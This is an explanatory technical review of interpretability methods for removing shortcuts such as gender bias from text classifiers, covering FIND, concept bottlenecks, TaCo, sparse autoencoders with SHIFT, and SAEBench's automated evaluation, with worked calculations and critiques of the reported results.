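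One reason is that the sources occupy different regions of BERT's feature space. A linear classifier could separate them with high accuracy from the features alone. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the extreme end of any feature often resemble one another in several ways. Annotators may then notice a topic that these sentences share, even if the feature doesn't track that topic elsewhere. Random combinations of features produced patterns about as often as individual features did, which fits this explanation.

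A few unusual sentences can also rank highly for many features. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 features. The most unusual 1% of the Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion remained when the researchers left those sentences out.

Annotators sometimes saw patterns that others did not. Some found patterns in almost every set they examined, while others found them in just over half.

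Some features have a stable relationship with particular words. The researchers sorted the sentences from each source into five groups by a feature's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of feature-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed the same trend in all four sources. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four sources at once, so general meanings exist, but most trends found in one source were absent or different in another.

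A word cloud drawn from training texts alone may therefore describe a feature accurately on those texts and still mislead about new ones. Suppose a feature's cloud, drawn from clothing reviews, contains "comfortable", "soft" and "perfect fit", and a worker keeps the feature as evidence of a positive review. In music reviews, the same feature might respond most strongly to descriptions of quiet songs. The worker judged the cloud correctly, but the feature would push the classifier towards "positive" for a bad reason. A worker might also switch off a feature that looks irrelevant in the training texts but detects useful evidence elsewhere.

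This weakness matters most when people disable features to prepare a classifier for texts from a new source, as in FIND's third experiment. A word cloud drawn from the training data is still informative about a shortcut that affects texts similar to that data.

It is uncertain how far the finding applies to fine-tuned classifiers. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT before fine-tuning, and their annotators saw whole sentences instead of word clouds. Fine-tuning may make the features more specific to the task and so more consistent. Wong and colleagues' word clouds use every validation sentence, not only the ten extreme ones, but those sentences still come from a single source.

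Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking interpretations on several datasets. A developer using FIND could draw a second word cloud for each feature from texts like those the classifier will process in use. These texts would not need labels, because a cloud depends only on the feature's values. But someone would then have to judge each feature twice, which adds to the workload that sparse output layers were meant to reduce.

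### Features trained to match named concepts

Developers can decide before training what each feature should detect, instead of interpreting the features afterward. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named units, which are the only units the output layer can use. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built classifiers with this kind of layer from pretrained networks, including RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

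They first asked ChatGPT to list concepts related to each class. For Yelp reviews, this produced 248 concepts, such as "overpriced" and "amazing flavors". A separate network converted each concept and each review into a vector, and the researchers used the dot product of the two vectors to score how well the concept fitted the review. They trained the units to reproduce these scores. Finally, they fitted a sparse output layer with an elastic-net penalty, as Wong and colleagues had done.

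The scores were often poor, so the researchers corrected them before training the units. They set a score to zero if it was negative or if ChatGPT had listed the concept under a class other than the review's label. For example, "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, so its score became zero in every positive review, even one that complained about the prices.

With this correction, the classifiers performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers.

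| Dataset | Ordinary RoBERTa | Named concepts, uncorrected | Named concepts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film sentiment) | 94.62% | 90.12% | 94.07% |
| Yelp (review sentiment) | 97.78% | 93.12% | 98.06% |
| AGnews (news topics) | 95.08% | 90.09% | 94.53% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.17% | 98.31% | 99.28% |

The named units themselves therefore reduce accuracy little or not at all. Crowd workers also rated how well each unit's name fitted the texts that activated it most, giving an average of 4.12 out of 5.

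A user can remove a concept by switching off its unit or deleting its weights in the output layer. Sun and colleagues call this concept unlearning and demonstrated it with "overpriced", reasoning that people in different places disagree about what counts as expensive. One review praised the lobster tails but complained about the price. Removing the concept changed the classifier's label for this review from negative to positive, with "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" then contributing most.

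Across the test set, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. Sun and colleagues then used another language model to check whether these reviews described something as overpriced. It classified 2,162 of them, or 79%, as strongly doing so.

The researchers don't report the accuracy after this change, but it can be estimated from their other figures. The standard Yelp test set has 38,000 reviews, so a classifier with 98.06% accuracy makes about 737 mistakes. Each changed prediction either corrected a mistake or created one. Even if the change corrected all 737 mistakes, it created 1,989 new ones, and accuracy fell to about 94.8%. If it corrected none, accuracy fell to about 90.9%. Changing one unit out of 248 therefore lowered accuracy by between 3 and 7 percentage points, assuming that the researchers used this classifier and the full test set.

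That loss comes partly from the user's choice to change the task from predicting what customers thought of their visit to judging the food and service. The Yelp labels reflect the customers' own ratings, and many customers consider a high price a good reason for a low rating. "Overpriced" is therefore relevant evidence for predicting those labels, unlike the name of a newsgroup member.

The 564 changed reviews that did not strongly describe high prices suggest that the unit detects more than its name implies. This may be due to the correction step, which trained the unit to stay at zero in positive reviews that mention high prices. The unit therefore had to learn something about whether a review was negative overall, and switching the unit off could also remove general evidence of dissatisfaction. This explanation is inferred from the training procedure, but it implies that a unit with a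 readable name can still mix features.

In this method, ChatGPT lists the concepts, and a person chooses which to switch off by reading their names instead of interpreting hundreds of word clouds. However, ChatGPT lists concepts that ought to be relevant to a class, so it is unlikely to suggest a shortcut such as the name of a frequent poster. If the network still used that shortcut, its influence would have to pass through a unit named after a relevant concept, and a person reading the list would not see it.

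### Removing directions from the final vector

In *TaCo* (Targeted Concept Erasure), Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) let a program choose what to remove. The program looks for directions in the final vector that reveal an attribute, such as gender, and deletes them. A direction is a fixed combination of all the hidden features, so removing one can change every number in the vector.

The researchers tested it on the full Bias in Bios dataset, with about 440,000 biographies and 28 occupations. In a preliminary test, RoBERTa could predict a person's gender from the original biographies with 99% accuracy. It still reached 90% after the researchers removed explicit indicators such as "he" and "she" and retrained it, so removing gender words is not enough for a transformer. An annotator who looked only for gender words in word clouds, as in FIND's stricter rule, would miss much of the remaining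 information.

TaCo starts by collecting the final vectors of all the texts in a table, A, and approximating it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ UW

Each row of W is a direction, which the researchers call a concept, and the corresponding column of U records how strongly that concept is present in each text. They kept 20 concepts, so a text's vector is approximately u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + u₂₀w₂₀. Removing the third concept deletes the term u₃w₃.

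To choose which concepts to remove, TaCo trains one classifier to predict gender from the vectors and uses another to predict occupation. It then varies the strength of each concept and measures how much the two classifiers' outputs change, using a statistic called the total Sobol index, which includes the concept's effect in combination with others. TaCo removes the concepts with the highest ratio of importance for gender to importance for occupation. For example, a concept with scores of 0.30 for gender and 0.05 for occupation has a ratio of 6, so TaCo would remove it before one with scores of 0.40 and 0.50, even though the second reveals more about gender.

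After removing the chosen concepts, the researchers trained a new classifier to predict occupation. They repeated the experiment with one to 19 concepts removed from four transformers: RoBERTa, DistilBERT, DeBERTa and T5. As they removed more concepts, a small neural network had more difficulty predicting gender from what remained. For a given loss of accuracy on occupations, TaCo hid gender from such networks better than three earlier methods designed mainly to hide it from linear classifiers.

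Jourdan and colleagues plot the accuracy lost at each setting and describe the effect on occupation prediction as minimal for the best versions. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), Jourdan's thesis, likewise describes the edited vectors as "highly accurate at the task". The loss depends on how many concepts the user removes, so there is no single figure to compare with FIND's. The experiments also measured bias differently. FIND's compared errors on texts about men and women, while TaCo's measured how well another classifier could guess a person's gender. An accurate occupation classifier can't reduce those guesses to chance, because knowing that someone is a nurse already makes it likely that she is a woman.

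TaCo argues that no classifier can recover the deleted information. This is true of information found only in the removed directions, but the remaining directions may still reveal gender. The paper acknowledges that a concept, like a mixed feature, can contain information about both gender and occupation. TaCo uses a ratio to decide each such case, and the ratio does not account for whether the evidence is legitimate.

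A person can still inspect the concepts. Jourdan and colleagues applied an explanation method to them and found that the concepts from one of their three ways of splitting the table were meaningful to readers, though this varied with the method. But this inspection did not affect which concepts were removed. TaCo needs people to name the attribute in advance and supply a gender label for each training text, so it could not have revealed that a newsgroup classifier relied on "Keith".

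## Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT: disabling features inside a language model

Word clouds for BERT describe features that people often find hard to interpret, and TaCo needs someone to name the shortcut in advance. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid both problems with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They expressed a language model's internal vectors in terms of a much larger set of features that are easier to interpret, inspected the few dozen that most affected a classifier, and disabled those they judged irrelevant to the task.

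The language model was Pythia-70M, a small transformer with about 70 million parameters. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The researchers turned it into a classifier by adding an output layer, as developers do with BERT.

### Why single neurons are hard to judge

A neuron here is one number in one of the model's internal vectors. Marks and colleagues looked at the neurons with the largest effects on a classifier of biographies and could make little sense of them. One seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, but it responded more strongly to any token in a sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell whether it helped the classifier detect gender or occupation.

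*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes a common explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to overlap. Suppose a model has only two neurons and represents "she" as the vector (1, 0) and nursing as (0.6, 0.8). Anyone who inspects the first neuron will find that it responds to both concepts, and setting it to zero will remove "she" along with part of the evidence for nursing.

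Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable neurons and features were, from 0 to 100. The neurons that mattered most to the biography classifier scored 36.0 on average, while the most important of the new features scored 81.5. Randomly chosen features scored 52.8, so many of them were still hard to interpret. The raters came from an online group for people interested in AI safety, and crowd workers might have found the task harder.

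### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is the vector for one token at one place in the model, the SAE gives

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed vector of length one that gives the direction of feature i. The number fᵢ(x) is that feature's value for this token, and it is zero for most features. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part that the rest of the sum does not reproduce.

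Pythia-70M's vectors have 512 numbers, and each SAE had 64 times as many features, or 32,768. To calculate their values, an SAE multiplies x by a table of weights, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

where x̂ is the sum without the error. The first term is the length of the error. The second penalises the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, much as the penalty on absolute sizes does in the elastic net. Marks and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and trained on about two billion tokens from The Pile, a large collection of general text. The training used no labels, so nobody had to decide in advance what the features should detect.

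They trained SAEs for the embeddings and for three places in each of the model's six layers: the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward network, and the residual stream, which is the running vector that each layer adds to. The average number of features active per token ranged from 3 to 215, depending on the place.

### What disabling removes and what the error keeps

To disable a set of features S, SHIFT sets their values to zero and leaves the rest of the sum alone. The new vector is

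x′ = x − Σ_{i in S} fᵢ(x)vᵢ

In the example with two neurons, suppose "she" has a value of 2 for some token, nursing has a value of 1, the constant is zero and the error is (0.1, −0.1). The vector is then (2.7, 0.7). Disabling "she" subtracts (2, 0) and leaves (0.7, 0.7), which is the whole nursing vector plus the error. Setting the first neuron to zero would leave (0, 0.7) and also remove the 0.6 that nursing contributed to that neuron.

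The remaining vector also contains the whole error. If the true strength of "she" was 2.1 and the SAE estimated it as 2, the missing 0.1 is part of the error and stays in the vector. Muhamed and colleagues cite research that found that SAEs systematically underestimate how active their features are, because the penalty favors small values. A shortcut can also remain because the dictionary has no feature for it.

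In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, the error accounted for between 1% and 17% of the variance in the vectors. In a separate test on grammar, removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects. Keeping the errors therefore protects the model, because they contain useful information. But nobody can inspect that information feature by feature, and SHIFT can't separate the useful part from any part that reveals gender.

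Disabling a feature in an early layer also changes everything that later layers calculate from it. For example, disabling a feature that detects "she" may weaken a later feature that combines "she" with other clues. FIND's mask, by contrast, changes only the connections to the output layer.

### Estimating each feature's effect

The biography classifier read Pythia's residual stream after the fifth layer, so it depended on 16 SAEs with 524,288 features in total. Many of these were never active on a sample of text, but the rest were still far too many to inspect. SHIFT therefore estimates how much the classifier depends on each feature.

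The measure is m = −log C(y|x), where x now stands for a whole text and C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to its correct label y. It is zero when that probability is one, and it rises as the probability falls. The effect of disabling a feature with value a is

IE = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x)

IE stands for indirect effect. If it is positive, disabling the feature makes the classifier less sure of the correct label. Calculating it exactly would require a separate run of the model for every feature, so researchers use an approximation:

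IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (0 − a)

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes when a increases slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the features. This method is called attribution patching.

The approximation can underestimate a feature's importance when the classifier is already confident. Suppose the classifier's score for "nurse" is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, and the "she" feature contributes 2 of those 3 points. Removing the feature would lower the score to 1 and the probability to 0.73, a drop of 0.22. The approximation estimates a drop of only 0.09 because it uses the slope at a score of 3, where the probability changes little.

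Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version based on integrated gradients. It takes the gradient at ten evenly spaced values from 0 up to nine-tenths of a and uses the average:

IE ≈ −a × (1/10) Σₖ ∂m/∂a, calculated at ka/10 for k = 0, 1, …, 9

In the example this gives 0.29, much closer to the true effect. (Their published formula omits the division by ten, which changes only the scale.) They compared both approximations with exact effects on 30 sentences from the grammar task. The simpler one was generally good but underestimated some effects in the early layers, where the second was more accurate.

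They added up each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography and averaged the totals over many biographies. They kept features whose average effect was larger than 0.1 in either direction. This left 67 features to inspect, roughly twice as many as in one of FIND's classifiers.

Like the elastic net, these estimates don't show whether a feature is a shortcut or good evidence. If every nurse in the training data is a woman, features for "she" and "hospital" will both appear on the list with positive effects, so a person still has to judge them.

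### What the inspectors saw

For each feature, Marks and colleagues looked at the passages and tokens from The Pile that activated it most, which show what the feature responds to. They also disabled the feature and looked at which tokens' probabilities changed most in Pythia's next-word predictions, to see how it affects the model's predictions.

One feature, in an attention layer, responded to words about women in biographies of women and made the model more likely to predict words such as "husband" and "née" next. The researchers judged that it detected gender, so they disabled it. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Many of the 67 features detected gendered pronouns or names, and a few responded to topics such as science and academia. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant and kept 12.

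The inspector can also look at the tokens a feature promotes, which FIND's word clouds don't show. If a feature's top passages are all biographies of female nurses, the inspector can't tell from them whether the feature detects the gender or the job, but "husband" among the promoted tokens suggests gender.

The inspectors used no labelled texts beyond the training data and no extra biographies from the dataset. That makes the method practical when labels are scarce, but they judged the features on text from The Pile and then disabled them in a classifier for biographies. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that BERT's neurons can seem to change their meaning between sources. SAE features may be more stable, and The Pile covers many kinds of writing, but the researchers don't report checking their interpretations on the biographies.

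### A classifier that could rely entirely on gender

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

They kept Pythia fixed, averaged its vectors over all the tokens in each biography, and trained only the output layer. They chose the training settings to suit the original classifier and one trained on balanced data, rather than to favor SHIFT.

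They report three scores on the balanced set. Profession accuracy is the share of people whose occupation the classifier gets right. Gender accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% on this measure. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups, so good results on the other groups can't hide poor results on, for example, male nurses.

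| Version | Profession | Worst group | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to detect gender. Disabling the 55 features raised its profession accuracy by 26.6 percentage points and brought its gender accuracy close to 50%. Retraining the output layer on the same biased biographies raised profession accuracy by another 4.6 points.

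The balanced design also makes it possible to calculate the loss in accuracy. A correct answer about occupation also matches the person's gender for male professors and female nurses, but never for female professors and male nurses. Because the four groups are equal in size, average accuracy is the profession score plus the gender score minus 50 for the first two groups, and the profession score minus the gender score plus 50 for the other two.

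| Version | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| SHIFT | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Oracle | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Disabling the features raised the error rate on people like those in the training data from 0.7% to 7.5%, and retraining lowered it only to 4.9%. The newsgroup classifiers in the FIND study had a similar loss of accuracy on messages from their own source. The oracle, which learned from balanced data, did no better than SHIFT on these people, so the error rate probably rose because the classifier could no longer use a clue that had been unusually helpful for them.

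### What the other methods were allowed to use

Concept bottleneck probing is the fairest comparison for SHIFT because it also used only the biased labels. The researchers chose 20 keywords related to the two occupations, such as "patient", "clinic", "tenure" and "dissertation". They got a vector for each keyword from Pythia and measured how similar each biography's vector was to each keyword's vector. They then trained an output layer to predict the occupation from these 20 similarities alone.

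This method also depends on human judgement, but people name good evidence instead of rejecting bad evidence. It scored 83.3% on professions, though some gender information evidently still reached the classifier. A keyword's vector may contain gender associations, for example if Pythia represents "nurse" as similar to words about women. SHIFT scored higher even before retraining. But the comparison covers only one list of keywords, and a different list might do better or worse.

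The two skylines used information that SHIFT doesn't have. For the feature skyline, the researchers disabled the 55 of the same 67 features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. Choosing them this way requires balanced biographies with gender labels. The feature skyline's profession accuracy was 88.5%, the same as SHIFT's, and Marks and colleagues conclude that their own judgements were highly informative.

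That conclusion needs some care, because any two sets of 55 features out of 67 have at least 43 in common. A set chosen at random would include, on average, 45 of the 55 that the researchers rejected. In effect, they were choosing which 12 to keep. Disabling 55 features at random would have been a useful comparison, as it would have been for FIND, but the paper doesn't report one.

SHIFT also seems to beat the feature skyline on the worst group, by 76.0% to 62.9%, but the skyline's published scores are inconsistent. Its other two scores imply that female professors and male nurses averaged 84.2%. If one of those groups scored 62.9%, the other would have to score 105.5%. The scores are also impossible if the worst group was one of the other two. At least one figure must be wrong or come from a different sample, so SHIFT's apparent advantage is not good evidence for human judgement.

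The neuron skyline also used the balanced labels to choose its 55 neurons, which the researchers set to their average values instead of zero. Profession accuracy reached only 75.5%. The researchers had planned to run SHIFT itself on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. These results support using SAEs, because neurons were too hard to judge and even a selection based on labels removed the shortcut less effectively. But a neuron and an SAE feature are units of different sizes, so disabling the same number of each doesn't make the two interventions equal.

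The oracle had the greatest advantage because the researchers trained its output layer directly on balanced biographies labelled by profession. Its results show roughly what this kind of classifier can achieve when gender does not help predict profession.

### What retraining recovered

As in FIND, retraining changed only the output layer. It could adapt the weights to the remaining features but couldn't restore anything that disabling features had removed from Pythia's vectors. Retraining raised profession accuracy from 88.5% to 93.1%, so at least 4.6 percentage points of the shortfall came from poorly fitted weights.

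The retrained classifier matched the oracle's 93.0%, so the 55 disabled features contained little information about these two occupations that the remaining vectors couldn't supply. Some of the disabled features may still have been mixed features. For example, if one responded to both "she" and "ward", other features for hospital vocabulary could have made up for its loss. The Amazon classifiers in FIND's first experiment showed that disabling more features can leave too few substitutes.

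Professors and nurses are easy to tell apart without the disabled features, because their biographies have very different vocabularies. The disabled features might contain evidence that the remaining features lack when two occupations share most of their words, or when an abusive tweet insults someone over gender.

Gender accuracy fell slightly after retraining, from 54.0% to 52.0%, although retraining could have strengthened any gender information left in the error terms or in features below the threshold, much as it can strengthen a second gender filter in FIND. With the strongest gender features disabled, the words about each occupation were apparently the better clue, even on data where gender predicted every label.

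### The limits of one dataset and one small model

Marks and colleagues inspected the features themselves. They had chosen a dataset known for its gender bias, so they knew what kind of shortcut to expect. They present SHIFT as a method that works even when nobody knows the unintended signal in advance. The procedure doesn't require that knowledge, but they didn't test whether an inspector without it would reject the same features. The outside raters scored how interpretable features were and did not decide which ones to disable.

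The shortcut was also unusually simple. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the test with professors and nurses and varied where they disabled gender features. In their version, the original classifier scored 59% on professions.

| Where they disabled features | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 86% |
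| First five layers only | 84% |
| Embeddings and first five layers | 88% |
| Residual stream after the fifth layer, with one newer SAE | 90% |

An embedding depends only on the token, so an embedding feature can detect "she" or "husband" but can't use the surrounding sentence. Disabling only embedding features gave 27 of the 29 points gained by using all 16 SAEs. A program that deleted a list of gendered words might therefore have done nearly as well on this dataset. Success on this test hardly depended on finding complicated features inside a language model, although that doesn't count against SHIFT as a procedure.

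Biased training data does not always produce a severe gender shortcut, because the shortcut's strength also depends on the model. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on similarly biased biographies with Gemma-2-2B, a much larger language model, it relied mainly on profession. Its answers matched the occupation 86% of the time and the gender 64% of the time. There was so little gender bias to remove that they reversed the exercise and disabled profession features to improve gender classification. The batch size and learning rate used to train the output layer also affected whether the classifier relied more on profession or gender.

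SHIFT also requires SAEs for the language model. Training them takes a lot of computation but is needed only once per model, because many classifiers can use the same SAEs.

### SHIFT and FIND compared

SHIFT follows the same basic sequence as FIND but carries out each step differently.

| Step | FIND | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the features | Filters learned from the classifier's training texts | SAE features learned from general text |
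| Choose which to show | All 30 | The 67 with the largest estimated effects |
| Show what they detect | Word cloud from the training texts | Passages from The Pile and promoted tokens |
| Judge them | Ten workers say which class the cloud suits | The researchers say whether the feature is relevant |
| Disable | Cut the connection to the output layer | Subtract the feature from the model's vectors |
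| Retrain | Output layer, always | Output layer, optional |

The most important change is in how the features are learned. FIND's filters learn whatever helps with one small training set, so a filter can easily combine "his" with "surgical expertise". An SAE is trained to reconstruct vectors from many kinds of text using few features at a time, which encourages separate features for separate patterns. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had suggested combining FIND with a technique of this general kind to deal with mixed features. SAEs don't guarantee this separation, but the test on professors and nurses suggests that it was good enough to remove one shortcut with little loss.

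Choosing features by their effects makes inspection possible in a large model, but the inspector would never see a shortcut spread over many features that each have an effect below 0.1. FIND's users, by contrast, see every feature that the output layer can use.

SHIFT's inspectors judge only whether a feature is relevant, so their answers, unlike FIND's vote, don't identify relevant features that count towards the wrong class. The sign of a feature's estimated effect could show that it is harmful, but only if it does harm on the training data.

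When there is a single SAE just below a linear output layer, disabling works almost as it does in FIND. If w is the row of weights for one class, the class's score, leaving aside the output layer's own constant, is

w·x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)(w·vᵢ) + w·b + w·ε(x)

Each SAE feature now has its own weight in the decision, w·vᵢ, and disabling a feature removes its term from the sum, as FIND's mask does. Unlike in FIND, the error can still influence the score through the last term. Averaging over the tokens of a biography doesn't change this, because the formula also holds for the averages. Karvonen and colleagues got their 90% with an SAE in this position. They used a TopK SAE, a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the largest feature values and sets the rest to zero.

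The Bias in Bios scores for FIND and SHIFT don't establish which method is better, because the two studies used different data. FIND's classifiers separated surgeons from nurses, and their training data included some women surgeons and some male nurses. The test set had the same natural imbalance, so using gender raised their scores. SHIFT's classifier separated professors from nurses after training on data in which gender matched profession in every example, and its test set was balanced, so using gender did not help. These differences explain why FIND's original classifiers had a macro F1 of 0.950 while SHIFT's had an accuracy of 61.9%, and why disabling gender features lowered FIND's main score but raised SHIFT's. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same biographies.

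### Specialised autoencoders and the loss of the human judge

An SAE trained on general text may lack features for patterns that are rare there but common in a particular task. In late 2024, Muhamed and colleagues tried to fill such gaps. They used five biographies to search The Pile for passages with similar content, about 8 million tokens in all, and trained the existing SAEs further on those passages. The specialised SAEs activated 908 features above a small threshold, compared with 602 for the general ones, and captured some of what had previously been left in the error terms.

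The researchers tested these SAEs on the same professor and nurse data, but no person judged the features. A program ranked them by their contribution to gender accuracy on the balanced set, as in the feature skyline, and tried disabling between 1 and 200 of them. The researchers chose the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set.

| SAEs | Profession | Worst group | Profession, retrained | Worst group, retrained |
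|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 90.2% | 88.5% | 93.4% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to one-eighth | 80.5% | 48.6% | 80.0% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to one-eighth | 89.6% | 78.8% | 93.2% | 88.5% |

Muhamed and colleagues emphasise the rise in worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%, but there are two reasons to doubt its size. First, the scores for the general SAEs are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained through human judgement, so the comparison probably combines the effect of better SAEs with that of using balanced labels to select features. Second, the specialised SAEs' gender accuracy of 53.4% implies an average accuracy of 86.8% for female professors and male nurses. The worst group can't have scored above that average, as the reported 88.5% would require, if all the figures come from the same balanced test set. After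 retraining, the specialised SAEs' advantage on the worst group was only half a percentage point.

Relying on the skyline also gives up SHIFT's main attraction, which is that it needs no labelled data in which gender and profession are uncorrelated. A developer who had such data could train the oracle directly and get 93.0% without any SAEs.

The smaller SAEs give clearer evidence of how much the results depend on the dictionary. The researchers kept only the first 4,096 features of each general SAE, which removed most of the features that a person or program could have disabled. Gender accuracy was still 68.2% with the best selection, and retraining left it at 68.8%. After further training on the retrieved passages, SAEs of the same size brought it down to 52.2%.

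## Replacing the human inspector, 2024 to 2026

Marks and colleagues inspected 67 features to repair one classifier with SHIFT. A researcher who wanted to compare hundreds of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) this way would have to inspect a new set of features for each one. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues therefore turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs. In one version, a language model judges the features. In the other, a program picks them using labels for the shortcut. UNMASK, a system from 2026, looks for shortcuts in the texts themselves rather than in hidden features.

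### A language model as the judge

The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, it received four worked examples, the five passages from 10,000 random web texts that activated the feature most, and the five tokens that the feature promoted most. It summarised the passages and tokens, then scored how strongly the feature related to each of several concepts, such as gender, professor and nurse. A score of 4 meant that most of the evidence clearly concerned the concept. A score of 1 meant that no passage concerned the concept directly, but single tokens were distantly connected to it.

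The program selected the features with the largest effects on the biased classifier and disabled those that the judge rated as unrelated to the intended classes. If the judge missed a connection, the classifier could lose a useful feature. Because the judge tended to miss connections, the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as a relation. But with a threshold this low, a feature that mainly detects gender but also promotes one word about hospitals could score 1 for "nurse" and stay in the classifier.

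To check the judge, the researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt after looking at the disagreements. They then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa between the judge and the researchers was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each labeled half of the features as related to gender, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.44 would mean they agreed on 72%. That is modest for a concept as plain as gender. The researchers also seem to have measured agreement on the same examples they had used to revise the prompt, which would make the figures too high.

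The table shows the researchers' best results with any of their SAEs, for two pairs of occupations and two language models. The Gemma-2-2B rows come from the reversed exercise, in which they disabled profession features.

| Model | Occupations | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor, nurse | 72% → 91% | 77% → 52% |
| Pythia-70M | Architect, journalist | 63% → 88% | 86% → 53% |
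| Gemma-2-2B | Professor, nurse | 86% → 65% | 64% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect, journalist | 80% → 55% | 69% → 94% |

SHIFT's original test covered only professors and nurses, so the similar gain for architects and journalists is useful new evidence. But picking the best SAE after seeing the scores makes every row show a better result than a typical attempt would get.

### Choosing features without a judge

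The version without a judge uses a probe, a small linear classifier that predicts some concept from a language model's vectors. The researchers train one probe to predict the shortcut itself, such as gender, and rank the SAE features by how much each contributes to it. The score of feature a for concept c is

I(a, c) = (d_a · P)(mean value with c − mean value without c)

Here d_a is the feature's direction and P holds the probe's weights, so the first factor measures how strongly the feature pushes the probe's answer. The second measures how much more active the feature is in texts that contain the concept than in texts that don't. For example, a "she" feature with a first factor of 0.5 and an average activation of 2.0 in women's biographies and 0.2 in men's would score 0.5 × (2.0 − 0.2) = 0.9. A comma feature with the same first factor and an average of 1.5 in both groups would score zero.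 The program disables the features with the largest absolute scores. Marks and colleagues had called this selection the feature skyline.

Karvonen and colleagues scored their SAEs with and without the judge's filter and found a correlation of 0.81 between the two sets of scores. SAEs that did well under one procedure usually did well under the other, which supports using the cheaper procedure, without the filter, to rank them. But a correlation doesn't measure whether the filter made repairs better or worse overall. If the filter had raised every score by 0.3, or lowered every score by 0.3, the correlation would be perfect. The 0.81 correlation therefore doesn't show that inspection adds nothing to the repair of a particular classifier.

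One check suggests that the judge did detect a real problem. In a related test without the judge, an untrained SAE scored relatively well, although it was very unlikely to have separated the concepts into a few readable features. It had about 9,000 features active at once, far more than the 2,304 numbers in each of Gemma's vectors. Scores with and without the judge began to agree only after training had reduced the number of features active at once.

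Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the test one of eight in *SAEBench*, a public benchmark for SAEs, and dropped the judge. They reported that both people and a language model found the features chosen by the probe interpretable and matched to the target concepts. Dropping the judge also avoided its cost and possible biases.

### The spurious correlation removal score

The benchmark measures how much of the accuracy lost to a shortcut comes back after the program disables the chosen features:

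S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced texts, A_abl is its accuracy after features are disabled, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended labels. A score of 1 means all of the lost accuracy returned, and 0 means none did. The biased classifier is not retrained after the features are disabled, according to *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a later study that uses the score.

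SHIFT's results for professors and nurses give

(88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1 = 0.86

The neuron skyline, at 75.5%, would get 0.44. The score becomes negative if disabling features makes the classifier worse, and it depends heavily on the original gap between the biased classifier and the oracle. Losing one percentage point of accuracy would lower the score by 0.03 in SHIFT's test, but by 0.2 if the biased classifier had started at 90% and the oracle at 95%.

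A high score also doesn't always mean that the program removed an objectionable bias. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the rule for choosing which features to disable. If the biased classifier is less accurate on profession than on gender, the program disables gender features. Otherwise it disables profession features and measures the gain in gender accuracy. Either direction can test whether an SAE separates the two concepts, but only disabling gender features is useful to someone who wants a fairer classifier.

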